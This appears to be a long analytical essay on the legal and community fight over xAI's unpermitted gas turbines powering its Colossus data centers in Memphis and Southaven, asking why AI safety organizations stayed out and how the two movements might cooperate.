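| May 2025 | Letter asking for an emergency shutdown of Colossus 1 | NAACP |
| July 2025 | Appeal of the Colossus 1 permit | NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, through SELC |
| August 2025 | Press conference in Memphis on principles for data centers | NAACP, Justin J. Pearson, MCAP, Young, Gifted & Green, and two groups from outside Memphis |
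| September 2025 | Call for a protest at Fairley High School | Tigers Against Pollution |
| April 2026 | Lawsuit over the Southaven turbines | NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference, through SELC and Earthjustice |
| April 2026 | Appeal of the Southaven permit | NAACP, Safe and Sound Coalition, and Young, Gifted & Green, through SELC |
| May 2026 | Die-in at the gate of Colossus 1 | Seven people from a coalition of environmental and social justice groups |

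The people who spoke at the hearings mostly talked about pollution. Fortune reported that many speakers at the Memphis hearing in April 2025 objected to more pollution in a city that already had an F grade for ozone. Two weeks earlier, LaTricea Adams, the president of Young, Gifted & Green, had spoken at a town hall about xAI in a South Memphis church, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable* (2026).

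At the broadest gathering, nearly 70 people met at LeMoyne-Owen College in Memphis on August 22 and 23, 2025, to write principles for data centers. The NAACP (2025) described them as climate and community advocates, civil rights leaders, unions, policy advocates, "research hubs" and legal strategists. The two outside groups at the NAACP press conference were Alternatives for Community and Environment and the No Desert Data Center Coalition. Calma reports in *Tech companies 'be on alert,' NAACP says with new guiding principles* that the Climate Justice Alliance, a national network, also helped write the principles.

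Three weeks later, Tigers Against Pollution called a protest against "xAI's colonization". The students blamed local officials as much as the company. Their poster showed Musk and Brent Mayo of xAI next to the city and county mayors and employees of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the Memphis Flyer reported.

The die-in took place on May 1, 2026 (LaGrone, 2026, *Protesters block entrance to xAI's Memphis data center*). Seven people in respirators lay across the main driveway for two hours, one for each year the site had operated. MLK50 reported that an xAI employee on his way to work drove toward them and stopped less than 10 feet away. A police officer who had grown up nearby called the protest "a righteous cause" and said his mother and two of his children had bronchitis or asthma. He also told the protesters that xAI could not be blamed for all the area's problems. The protesters said they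 wanted xAI and other major polluters to leave Memphis.

In July 2026, U.S. Representative Frank Pallone (2026) wrote to Musk that the turbines created "a massive health risk" for vulnerable communities.

### Nine safety organizations

Nine organizations that work publicly on AI safety could plausibly have joined the Memphis dispute. PauseAI and Stop AI are protest groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combine research with advocacy. Encode lobbies for AI laws, the Midas Project monitors AI companies, and Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a legal nonprofit.

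None of the nine was a client in SELC's 2024 letter, a party to either permit appeal or a plaintiff in the lawsuit, and none was on the NAACP's list for the Memphis press conference. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* names only Earthjustice and SELC as the NAACP's lawyers, so LASST does not represent the NAACP in the lawsuit.

Web searches turn up no statement or protest by PauseAI or Stop AI about xAI's Memphis site. This is fairly good evidence that both groups stayed away, because groups that protest usually publicize it. A few of their members could still have attended a hearing on their own.

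It is unclear whether the other seven did anything about Memphis or Southaven outside these formal proceedings. A safety organization could have paid for an air monitor, advised a lawyer or signed a friend-of-the-court brief without becoming a party to the case. Hundreds of people also attended the hearings in each state, and the press named only a few of them.

### The November statement about Anthropic

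In November 2026 many leaders of these organizations signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic, which had been renting xAI's data centers for six months. The statement appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. CAIS led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers include the heads of CAIS, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Midas Project and PauseAI.

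The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for rules that serve its own interests, and used "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It does not mention turbines, Memphis or data centers.

The turbines would have supported the charge about branding. Anthropic had expanded into Colossus 2 while the data center ran on turbines without air permits, and a federal judge had rejected xAI's main defense of those turbines less than three weeks before the statement. A resident of Southaven might well consider this better evidence against a "safe AI company" than a change to a voluntary pledge.

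The statement, which does not mention the gas turbines, is only three sentences long and had to be worded so that people with very different views could sign it. Its signers included Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who campaigns for faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Some signers might have refused if it had mentioned the turbines. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what any one signer thinks of Memphis, but it does suggest that the turbines were not central to the organizers' case against Anthropic.

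Two of the signers, Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate group 350.org. McKibben also founded Third Act, which belongs to a national coalition against data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers*. He is the clearest documented link between the two movements, a climate campaigner who joined a safety campaign. There is no comparable example of a safety leader joining the Memphis campaign.

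### What individuals wrote

Andy Masley, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, is the clearest example of a safety-minded writer who mentioned Memphis. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, and many of them consider advanced AI one of the world's greatest dangers. Masley shares that worry but is best known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use.

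A 2026 post on how opposition to data centers relates to AI safety observes that companies often build training data centers far from large numbers of angry neighbors, and it names xAI's Colossus in Memphis as the exception. The post does not discuss the turbines, their permits or the NAACP's lawsuit.

Masley argues for staying out of data center fights partly on the grounds that these fights rarely affect the sites where labs train their most capable models. If Colossus is an exception, that part of his argument does not apply to Memphis. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no local campaign had yet blocked such a site. That is true of Memphis, where xAI's opponents have delayed and changed its plans but have not closed either data center.

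The software developer Simon Willison, who writes about AI but is not a safety advocate, noticed the turbines much earlier. In June 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that the Memphis data center should be "the biggest environmental scandal in AI right now". His post drew on Wittenberg's Politico article about the first year of the dispute. Anyone who followed AI closely could have known about the turbines by then, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the safety movement's absence over the following year.

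### Where the field put its effort

In July 2026, the month xAI's Southaven plant reached 69 temporary turbines, the AI safety advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The sum is 60 times what MCAP raised for its air monitors.

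Regulating the models themselves took up much of the field's attention that fall. On October 27, between Judge Brown's two rulings on the turbines, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, analyzed a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had written. He doubted that the bill was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The rest of his post covered topics such as placing independent evaluators inside the labs. One post by a prolific writer cannot show that he ignored Memphis elsewhere, but it gives a fair idea of what the field was arguing about.

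Safety advocates also protested outside offices. On November 19, more than 100 people gathered at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

Humans First, a conservative group that wants stricter rules on AI, planned nationwide rallies against data centers for July 18, 2026, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the rallies was near Memphis, but the plan shows that a group can campaign for AI regulation and against data centers at the same time.

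### What the Memphis groups want and how they see AI

The opponents in Memphis want different things from xAI. The people at the die-in wanted it to leave, while Young, Gifted & Green wants it to run its data centers on as much solar power as possible. Adams told the Anthropocene Alliance that Google had done "the exact opposite" of xAI across the river in West Memphis, Arkansas, where Google's data center comes with a 600-megawatt solar project and a large battery. She considers this close to a model of responsible development. The solar project would do little to reassure someone who fears what Google might train there.

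Protect Our Aquifer wants data centers to cool their equipment with treated wastewater instead of drinking water. Its director, Sarah Houston, advises other communities to draw up a list of demands before a company arrives, while the company still needs their land. Her advice is about bargaining with data center companies, and it assumes that many data centers will be built.

None of the court orders that the NAACP wants, as Earthjustice lists them, would restrict what xAI trains, except by limiting its power supply.

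More broadly, the NAACP holds that AI companies can build data centers if they meet certain conditions. *The Dirty Truth of AI*, an NAACP campaign page, accepts that the country will "progress in AI" and demands that people living near data centers not suffer for it. Abre' Conner, who leads the organization's environmental work, said at a later NAACP summit that AI had already changed the world, but that any data center built for it must put equity first.

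Conner grew up near phosphate plants in Florida, carried an inhaler to school and believes the plants contributed heavily to her asthma. She told Bloomberg Government (*NAACP Lawyer Links Data Center Fight to Civil Rights Legacy*, 2026) that AI companies were using "a lot of the same plays from other industries of the past". In this view, a data center matters mainly as the latest polluting plant in a Black neighborhood, and much less for what its computers do.

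The principles written in Memphis reflect this view. The NAACP's *Tech Without Pollution Frontline Framework and Community Guiding Principles* (2025) sets out nine principles covering health, jobs, energy and local control. It mentions two harms from AI itself, surveillance and automation that displaces workers, but does not mention people losing control of AI or using it for catastrophic attacks.

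One principle would appeal to many safety advocates, though: "voluntary promises are not enough", and there must be binding commitments, public disclosure and the authority to halt harmful operations. Safety advocates have made similar demands of the labs, several of which have weakened their voluntary promises to pause.

The NAACP's recommendations for 2026 include moratoriums on new or expanding AI data centers "when needed". Each moratorium would last until residents had full information about the project, and environmental monitoring and proper oversight were in place. PauseAI also wants a pause, but a company that met the NAACP's conditions could still train any model it liked.

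KeShaun Pearson has said more about AI itself than most of the other opponents, but only because an interviewer asked. He had been the most visible opponent of an AI company for well over a year when a writer profiling him for the Heinrich Böll Foundation asked whether his view of AI had changed. He replied that nobody had ever asked him that before.

Pearson called AI "overhyped" and said it was "not intelligence" and would not become sentient in the next couple of years. He doubted anyone really wanted the products and thought investors were inflating one of the worst bubbles ever. He also called AI a great idea that needed "a lot more ethical development" and complained that nobody was regulating it. Safety advocates also want AI regulated, but usually because they fear it will become too capable.

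The profile comes closer to their concerns than Pearson does. It traces the name Colossus to a 1970 film in which a defense supercomputer seizes control of the world's nuclear weapons. *Oil & Gas Watch*, an environmental news site, describes Grok's sexualized images of women and minors as part of the same fight as the turbines and the threat to drinking water.

Masley's reading of a national poll by the news outlet Heatmap suggests that Memphis is typical in this respect. When people could explain in their own words why they opposed data centers, very few gave an AI safety reason.

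### Whether either side approached the other

No Memphis group is known to have asked an AI safety organization for help or to have refused an offer. The principles welcome "all other spaces that connect to this struggle", which could include AI safety. They also require the people most affected to lead, and they warn against efforts to "dilute our vision". A safety group would probably have been welcome as a supporter, but not if it tried to make the campaign about superintelligence.

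The NAACP's 2026 recommendations refer readers to reports by Public Citizen, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Kapor Foundation and others, and link to a policy guide by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The list includes no AI safety organization, perhaps because safety organizations had published little that would help a resident prepare for a zoning meeting.

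An NAACP advocate writing in NPQ, a magazine about nonprofits, called for tactics that "reach broader audiences" and for "a united front". The advocate also asked supporters to invest in Black-led organizing and to listen to groups that had already lived through such fights. Safety advocates could have given money on those terms, though few of them had been through such fights themselves.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

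Safety advocates probably kept their distance mostly because they had different priorities. They think the main danger is what a model can do, and cleaner turbines would not change that. In 2026 they also had a federal bill to shape and an election to influence. An organization with a small staff could reasonably leave an air permit in Mississippi to others, especially when two experienced environmental law groups were already handling it.

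This explanation works less well for organizations that study the labs' conduct, which could have mentioned the turbines at almost no cost.

Masley also thinks that much of the opposition to data centers rests on misleading statistics, and he wants safety advocates to keep their distance from it so that people will trust them on stranger claims about the future. Some of the material about Memphis supports his concern. The Anthropocene Alliance repeats the unsupported claim that residents are four times as likely to get cancer. *The Dirty Truth of AI* says that xAI installed turbines to avoid buying power from the local utility, but xAI wanted the utility's power and did not want to wait for it.

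But a safety advocate could have avoided these claims and still supported the NAACP's central argument that xAI needed permits for its turbines, which the EPA's January 2026 rule and Judge Brown's reading of the law support. Masley's objection is a good reason to choose words carefully but a weaker reason to say nothing about Memphis.

Ties to the labs are a more uncomfortable explanation. For most of its five-year history, Anthropic counted the safety community among its closest allies, according to Nolan, and most of its early employees came from that community. Friends and former colleagues of Anthropic's staff might hesitate to oppose a data center the company depends on.

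However, the timing does not fit this explanation well. Anthropic had no connection with Colossus until May 2026, and safety advocates had been just as absent from the formal proceedings during the previous two years. By November, many of them had publicly broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If loyalty had been the main obstacle, their complaints should then have included the turbines, but the November statement did not mention them. Ties to Anthropic may have kept some individuals quiet after the lease, but they cannot explain the whole record.

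A shortage of money is not a convincing explanation either, at least for a group that could announce a $15 million project. But the two movements seem to draw on different donors. Earthjustice, for example, has received funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies, as Bloomberg Government disclosed. Donors often introduce the groups they fund to one another, so separate funding could have kept the two sides from meeting, though there is no direct evidence that this happened in Memphis.

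Mistrust probably matters more for future partnerships than for explaining the lack of one in Memphis, since nobody is known to have proposed one there. Some critics of Anthropic's lease blamed the ideas behind AI safety for the pollution, and Masley called the opposition to data centers "a minor mass moral panic", but these writers were commenting from outside the dispute.

Existing networks better explain who did come. MCAP, Protect Our Aquifer, and Young, Gifted & Green all belong to the Anthropocene Alliance, which also has organizing committees in Mississippi and Arkansas. SELC had represented MCAP's founders against the oil pipeline, and Earthjustice had worked with the NAACP on toxic air pollution and lead in drinking water. When xAI arrived, its opponents called people they already knew. The safety movement's contacts were mostly with researchers, AI companies and lawmakers, and none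 of its organizations is known to have had a working relationship in South Memphis before the first turbine arrived.

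## Arguments for and against a joint campaign, tested on Memphis

Safety advocates and the turbines' opponents never campaigned together, so the case for an alliance rests on general arguments about data center fights. Most of those arguments assume an ordinary data center that a company could build elsewhere. Some apply differently to Colossus 2, because it is a training campus that already exists and depends on turbines a judge could stop.

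### How much training a local fight could stop

Masley doubts that data center fights slow AI. By his estimate, labs train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and new restrictions mostly affect data centers that serve users. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for the public but barely affects training. A company that one county rejects can usually find another that wants it. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year statewide ban on data centers would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The delay would be even shorter if companies built some of the blocked projects elsewhere.

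Masley accepts that a restriction on one of the dozen training campuses would matter more. An injunction against the Southaven turbines would restrict one of those campuses, because Colossus 2 had no other source of power in May 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.11 million H100s. The whole world had about 20.2 million at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis. Tech Jack Solutions relays Epoch AI's finding that global capacity doubles every seven months. By early December, a little over eight months later, that gives:

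20.2 million × 2^(8.2 ÷ 7) ≈ 45 million

1.11 million ÷ 45 million ≈ 2.5%

If Colossus 2 stood idle for three months, the world would lose about 2.5% of three months' computing, or roughly two days' worth. That is at least five times Narayanan's figure for a statewide ban. The comparison is loose because progress also depends on better algorithms, and a lab can advance with less computing than it wanted.

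World capacity includes many chips that never train a frontier model. Epoch AI also covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Colossus 2 has about 6% of that. That share is probably closer to its share of frontier computing, though some of the 99 sites mainly run models for users.

The loss would be close to total for xAI itself, because Colossus 2 holds about 80% of the computing at the two Colossus sites and Anthropic leases the rest. In August xAI told the court that a sudden loss of power would harm "hundreds of millions of users worldwide", Benzinga (2026) reported.

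An injunction could therefore set back one lab by months and the whole field by days. That might appeal to someone who considers xAI unusually careless, but much less to someone who fears advanced AI from any lab, because the other campuses would keep running. Anthropic and the programming tool Cursor also use Colossus 2, so they would lose some computing capacity too.

### How fast xAI could replace the power

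If Judge Brown stopped only the turbines without catalysts, the 14 turbines that had catalysts in July could still generate about 230 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs 20% to 50% more power than its computing hardware draws, mainly for cooling. Allowing for that extra power, the 14 turbines could run between a sixth and a fifth of Colossus 2.

xAI has few quick substitutes. The agreed order with Mississippi forbids more temporary turbines in Southaven. According to Cleanview, the data center has only a small domestic gas line, so xAI could not easily put turbines beside the building in Memphis. In May 2025 the city utility was studying a grid connection of 260 to 1,100 megawatts, but xAI had not submitted a final request. If xAI took back Colossus 1 from Anthropic, it would recover about a quarter of the lost computing, and Anthropic's contract would probably delay that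 for months.

The best substitute for the temporary turbines is the permanent plant, which has its permit and a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, while Colossus 2 needs roughly 1,100 to 1,400 at full load. Once the permanent turbines are running, an injunction against the temporary ones would idle little or none of Colossus 2. xAI must retire the last temporary turbine by July 14, 2027, so it presumably expects to have the permanent plant by then. An injunction in January 2027 would idle Colossus 2 for about six months at most, and for less if xAI finished the permanent turbines in stages.

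Opponents may have more lasting influence over the expansion. Epoch AI expects the site's IT power to reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. Running at full load would then require at least 1,800 megawatts of generation, 50 percent more than the permanent plant can supply. Cleanview reports that xAI has ordered five large gas turbines with a combined capacity of 1,900 megawatts. To run them in Southaven, xAI would need another permit, and opponents would get another hearing. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, opponents used the permitting stage to win much cleaner equipment, but not a limit on what anyone trains there.

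A complete shutdown is also harder to win because so much computing depends on the turbines, and Brown must weigh the harm to xAI and its users. As that dependence grows, an injunction would appeal more to someone who wants to slow AI, but a judge would be more reluctant to grant it in full.

### A starting point or a bankshot

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, and his coauthor Sanders sympathize with local opponents but doubt that they can restrain the industry. They observe that campaigns tend to defeat early proposals that might never have gone ahead, while well-funded projects get through. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build.

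Schneier and Sanders suspect that AI companies would rather fight over data centers than over how their products should be used in schools, medicine and law. They see the companies' concentrated wealth and power as the real danger. They call opposition to data centers "just a starting point" and want people to go on to demand state regulation, a tax on AI computing, and AI systems under public control.

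Dave Karpf, who is writing a book on how Silicon Valley sells the future, thinks the local fights could do much more. He was answering the columnist David Wallace-Wells, who had called data centers a distraction. Karpf compares the activism to a bankshot, a shot in pool that reaches its target by bouncing off the cushion. In his account, AI companies need steady new products and announcements to keep investors' money coming. Local opposition slows construction, which slows the announcements, and then investors lose faith and the financial bubble bursts. After that, tech executives would have less political power, and the public would have more say over AI. He also favors local fights because state and local representatives may listen to voters when Congress won't.

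So far Memphis fits the more skeptical view. xAI is the kind of rich, determined builder that Schneier and Sanders expect to win. Its opponents got rid of the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1, but Colossus 2 grew from 239 megawatts in October 2025 to 946 in June 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic raised its spending there during the lawsuit. Any worry the opposition caused among investors or customers was not enough to slow construction.

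An injunction would be a better test of Karpf's theory, since it could idle a site that cost about $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI. Even then, investors might see a problem with xAI rather than with AI in general, and customers could move to xAI's competitors.

Safety advocates would not find it easy to partner with either side of this debate. Karpf wants AI to slow down because he thinks investors have overvalued it, whereas safety advocates mostly worry that it will work too well. Schneier and Sanders regard the labs' election spending on "AI safety" as more marketing than principle.

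Masley also worries that if voters come to see a data center ban as the toughest position on AI, a politician can support one, take the credit and leave the models unregulated. This is a fair objection to KeShaun Pearson's moratorium, but it applies much less to the NAACP's lawsuit. The lawsuit asks a judge to enforce an existing law against one company, and people are unlikely to mistake a ruling on air permits for a law on AI models.

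Masley says he could be badly wrong if the local fights lead to a national moratorium combined with strict limits on chip exports. He thinks that combination might be good policy. The Memphis groups could contribute to a movement for it, but their lawsuit would not bring it about.

### Where the aims part

Once xAI has permits and pollution controls for its turbines, the NAACP will have won its lawsuit, but xAI can still train any model it likes.

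| Possible outcome | For people near the turbines | For someone who fears advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catalysts on every turbine | Much less NOx, but probably about as much noise | Training continues |
| Grid power instead of turbines | No more exhaust or turbine noise from the plant | Training continues |
| xAI buys the nearest homes | Some families can leave; people farther downwind gain nothing | Training continues |
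| An injunction | Relief until xAI has permitted power | One lab loses most of its computing for up to several months |
| A moratorium that ends when builders meet local conditions | More time and bargaining power before the next project | A delay that a company can end by meeting the conditions |
| Outside tests of models before release | No change in exhaust or noise | A direct limit on dangerous models |

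Only an injunction or a moratorium gives both sides of the alliance something they want, and either would be temporary. Grid power could help xAI train its models, because it would free the company from lawsuits over its turbines. The people at the May die-in who want xAI to leave Memphis come closest to wanting a halt to training, but xAI could satisfy them by moving the same computers to another state.

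Money could also divide the two sides. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 Americans and asked those who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. The researchers calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. Anthropic pays xAI that much in less than six days at the May rate.

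People may act differently when a company makes them a real offer, and the question did not mention a gas plant half a mile away. Still, xAI could probably afford to settle with many of its neighbors without cutting back on AI training. It has already offered to buy homes near its Southaven sites. Residents would have every right to accept, but a safety group that had counted on them would lose allies.

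### Whether safety advocates could repeat the claims

Masley objects to misleading statistics and headlines, including a New York Times headline that people's taps ran dry when Meta built next door. He says the article was about the data center's construction, not its normal water use. He also objects to the common claim that data centers raised electricity bills by 267%. He traces that number to a wholesale price, not household bills, at one point on the grid near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed.

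The central claims about xAI's turbines are much sounder. In a separate post, Masley criticizes several of the news articles that he thinks turned the public against data centers, but he makes an exception for Wittenberg's Politico article about Memphis. He considers its subject one of the most serious real problems at any recent data center.

Advocates would still have to edit some of the claims they repeat. They could safely say that xAI ran dozens of large turbines in Southaven without air permits and that a federal judge has held that such turbines are not mobile sources, but not yet that a court has found xAI guilty of breaking the Clean Air Act.

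The pollution figures need more care. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports in its headline that the facility "allegedly emits" over 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These are presumably estimates of potential emissions, so "could emit" would be more accurate. Advocates should also avoid claiming that the turbines caused particular illnesses, because the air measurements are too limited to show how much pollution reached people.

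Even the number of turbines is easy to get wrong. Bot Mutiny notes that two news outlets gave different numbers when describing the same lawsuit. CNBC wrote of 27 turbines in Southaven, while TechCrunch quoted the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) on "at least 35" at "the Colossus site". The second number apparently refers to Colossus 1 in 2025. A careful safety organization would need to give the site and date each time it cites a number.

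Statements about permits are fairly easy to check because the state's order and the court filings are public. That makes the dispute a better subject for cautious people than most arguments about data centers and water.

### What the polls can and cannot show

Some people think opposition to data centers is really opposition to AI. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) describes the buildings as a stand-in for larger worries about AI, jobs and inequality. If that were right, AI safety advocates would already have millions of allies who only needed to hear the right argument.

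The reasons people give in their own words support the opposite conclusion. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. When Gallup asked opponents why in April, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% each for water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution or noise. Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI itself. The range is wide because Gallup reported two overlapping categories without saying how many people fell into both. In the University of Virginia's survey, the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

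Public opinion on the practical effects of data centers has also become more negative. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares two Pew Research Center surveys. Between January and August, the share of Americans who considered data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who considered them mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%.

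Better evidence for the stand-in theory is that most opponents don't say they live near a data center. Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll of 6,800 Americans by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, in which only 8% of data center opponents said they lived near one. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that Pew also found that living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views. Most opponents therefore aren't describing noise or exhaust they have experienced. They may be expressing a dislike of AI, or they may believe what they have read about water and electricity.

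A Caltech survey experiment had similar results. The researchers randomly assigned people different descriptions of a data center. A third read that it used about as much electricity each month as 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. The description made little difference, and more than 60% were opposed. This suggests that such comparisons do little to change people's views, but it doesn't show what shapes them.

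Many Americans also fear AI itself. In October 2026, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). About two-thirds opposed new data centers. Some people must both think AI is bad for society and oppose new data centers, but that doesn't mean one view causes the other.

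The polls suggest that AI motivates a minority of opponents and is a secondary worry for more of them. A single open-ended answer can miss part of someone's thinking, since people usually write down the first thing that comes to mind. About 80% of respondents to the Virginia survey said all five factors they were asked about, including AI development, had influenced them to some extent.

National polls are a poor guide to opinion in Memphis. The people who complain about the Southaven gas plant live beside it and can hear it, and speakers at the hearings talked about breathing and sleep. A safety organization that told them they were really worried about superintelligence would be wrong and probably unwelcome.

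### What the residents would gain

Residents need more lawyers less than a small community usually would. Earthjustice represents its clients free of charge, according to its *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), and SELC has worked on the dispute since 2024. The turbines have also had national press coverage for more than a year, so another organization's press release would add little.

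Money for measurements would help more. MCAP's air monitors cost $250,000, and Southaven needs a similar network and recordings of turbine noise over many nights. A large safety organization could pay for both.

Safety advocates could also offer technical knowledge that air pollution lawyers usually lack. The injunction dispute depends partly on what would happen to Grok if the turbines stopped. A judge might want to know how much of Colossus 2 trains new models and how much serves users, and whether and how quickly xAI could move the military's version of Grok to rented computers. Engineers who have worked at frontier labs could explain what is normally possible, even if only xAI knows the details of its own system. A credible plan for keeping essential services running would weaken xAI's claim that a shutdown would be catastrophic.

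### What the residents would risk

The most immediate danger of a joint campaign is to the lawsuit. The NAACP has asked for permits and pollution controls, which a court can order without taking a position on AI. If its partners announced that they wanted to stop Grok, xAI and the Justice Department could quote them as evidence that the case was an attack on a military supplier. That could hurt the NAACP when Brown considers the public interest.

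A safety partner could also draw attention away from the local pollution, since reporters may well choose to write about human extinction rather than formaldehyde in Southaven. The local groups and safety advocates also have different ideas about AI. Pearson considers it overhyped, while safety advocates want people to take its abilities more seriously. Masley worries that hostility to data centers often goes with the belief that AI is useless, which makes people less willing to think about its dangers. In a joint campaign, each side would have to let the other contradict it or say very little about AI.

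Allies might also leave. In *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, Teirstein and Yoder compare today's opposition with the early campaign against fracking, a method of extracting gas by forcing water into rock. New Yorkers of both parties worked to ban fracking, and the state did so in 2014. Then fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials presented opposition to fracking as a threat to energy production and workers, and the issue split along party lines. Only five states ban fracking today.

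This is a serious risk around Memphis, where the alliance between a Democratic city and a Republican county is still new. Many Southaven residents might leave a campaign that seemed to belong to the national Democratic Party, and some Memphis residents might leave one that courted conservatives. Safety groups that joined for the chance to slow AI training would also have little reason to stay after xAI got its permits, while the residents would still live in the area.

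Residents would also want to know where the money came from. Schneier and Sanders report that political action committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars for and against "AI safety" in a New York congressional primary. A grant from donors connected to Anthropic would come from people with an interest in a data center that runs on the turbines.

### Forms of cooperation, from slight to full

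Sharing evidence requires the least agreement and has already begun without any formal arrangement. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers partly so that the public can follow AI progress. Its profile of Colossus 1 used the county's turbine permit and SELC's appeal, including the appeal's satellite images, as sources. People who track AI computing could also send their own evidence directly to residents and their lawyers. For example, Cleanview counted 59 turbines in satellite images of Southaven from mid-May, when the regulator had confirmed only 46. The Memphis facts clearly support sharing evidence, since neither side would have to endorse the other's goals.

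The facts also support filing court briefs, as long as the briefs deal with enforcement. Anyone who wants private groups to be able to enforce future AI laws has a stake in whether the Justice Department can end a citizen suit over the plaintiffs' objections. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reported that xAI has filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the Fifth Circuit on the government's side. A safety organization could file one supporting the NAACP and explain why citizens need a way to act when regulators will not. It should ask the NAACP's lawyers first and leave out its views on superintelligence. A brief costs much less than a lawsuit, and the ruling could have effects well beyond this gas plant.

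Disclosure laws are a promising joint goal but harder to pass. A state could require large data centers to publish their sources of power, fuel use, generator hours and total computing capacity. Residents would learn of new turbines from the company instead of journalists, and safety researchers would know more about where labs can train frontier models. Masley points out that governments benefit from being able to find these campuses, and that pressure to scatter them into smaller buildings would make them harder to find. A law with a size threshold for reporting should therefore count linked buildings together, or companies could split a site to avoid reporting.

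Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to collect data and improve transparency. New York has paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, which gives its officials a chance to write rules for both. Mississippi is a less likely place to start, since its governor and regulator have both sided with xAI. Supporters should also avoid adding model-testing rules to a county's data center ordinance. The county has nobody to judge the tests, and a court challenge to those rules could delay the protections residents need.

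Funding makes sense for the residents if they control how to spend it. The case is weaker for a donor who only wants to reduce the risk from advanced AI, because an air monitor in Boxtown would do almost nothing to reduce it. Such a donor could still pay for work that supports enforcement, such as turbine counts or expert evidence for the injunction. A donor who also cares about clean air has a simpler reason to give. Either donor should publish the source of the money and commit it for several years, so that the project doesn't end when the donor loses interest.

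The Memphis facts do not support a joint campaign with one set of demands. The two sides could agree to oppose unpermitted turbines, but that agreement would end once xAI got its permits or a grid connection. A demand to end frontier training would require the NAACP to give up its position that companies can build data centers on fair conditions. If the campaign demanded only clean power, safety advocates would be using their influence on something that leaves the models unchanged.
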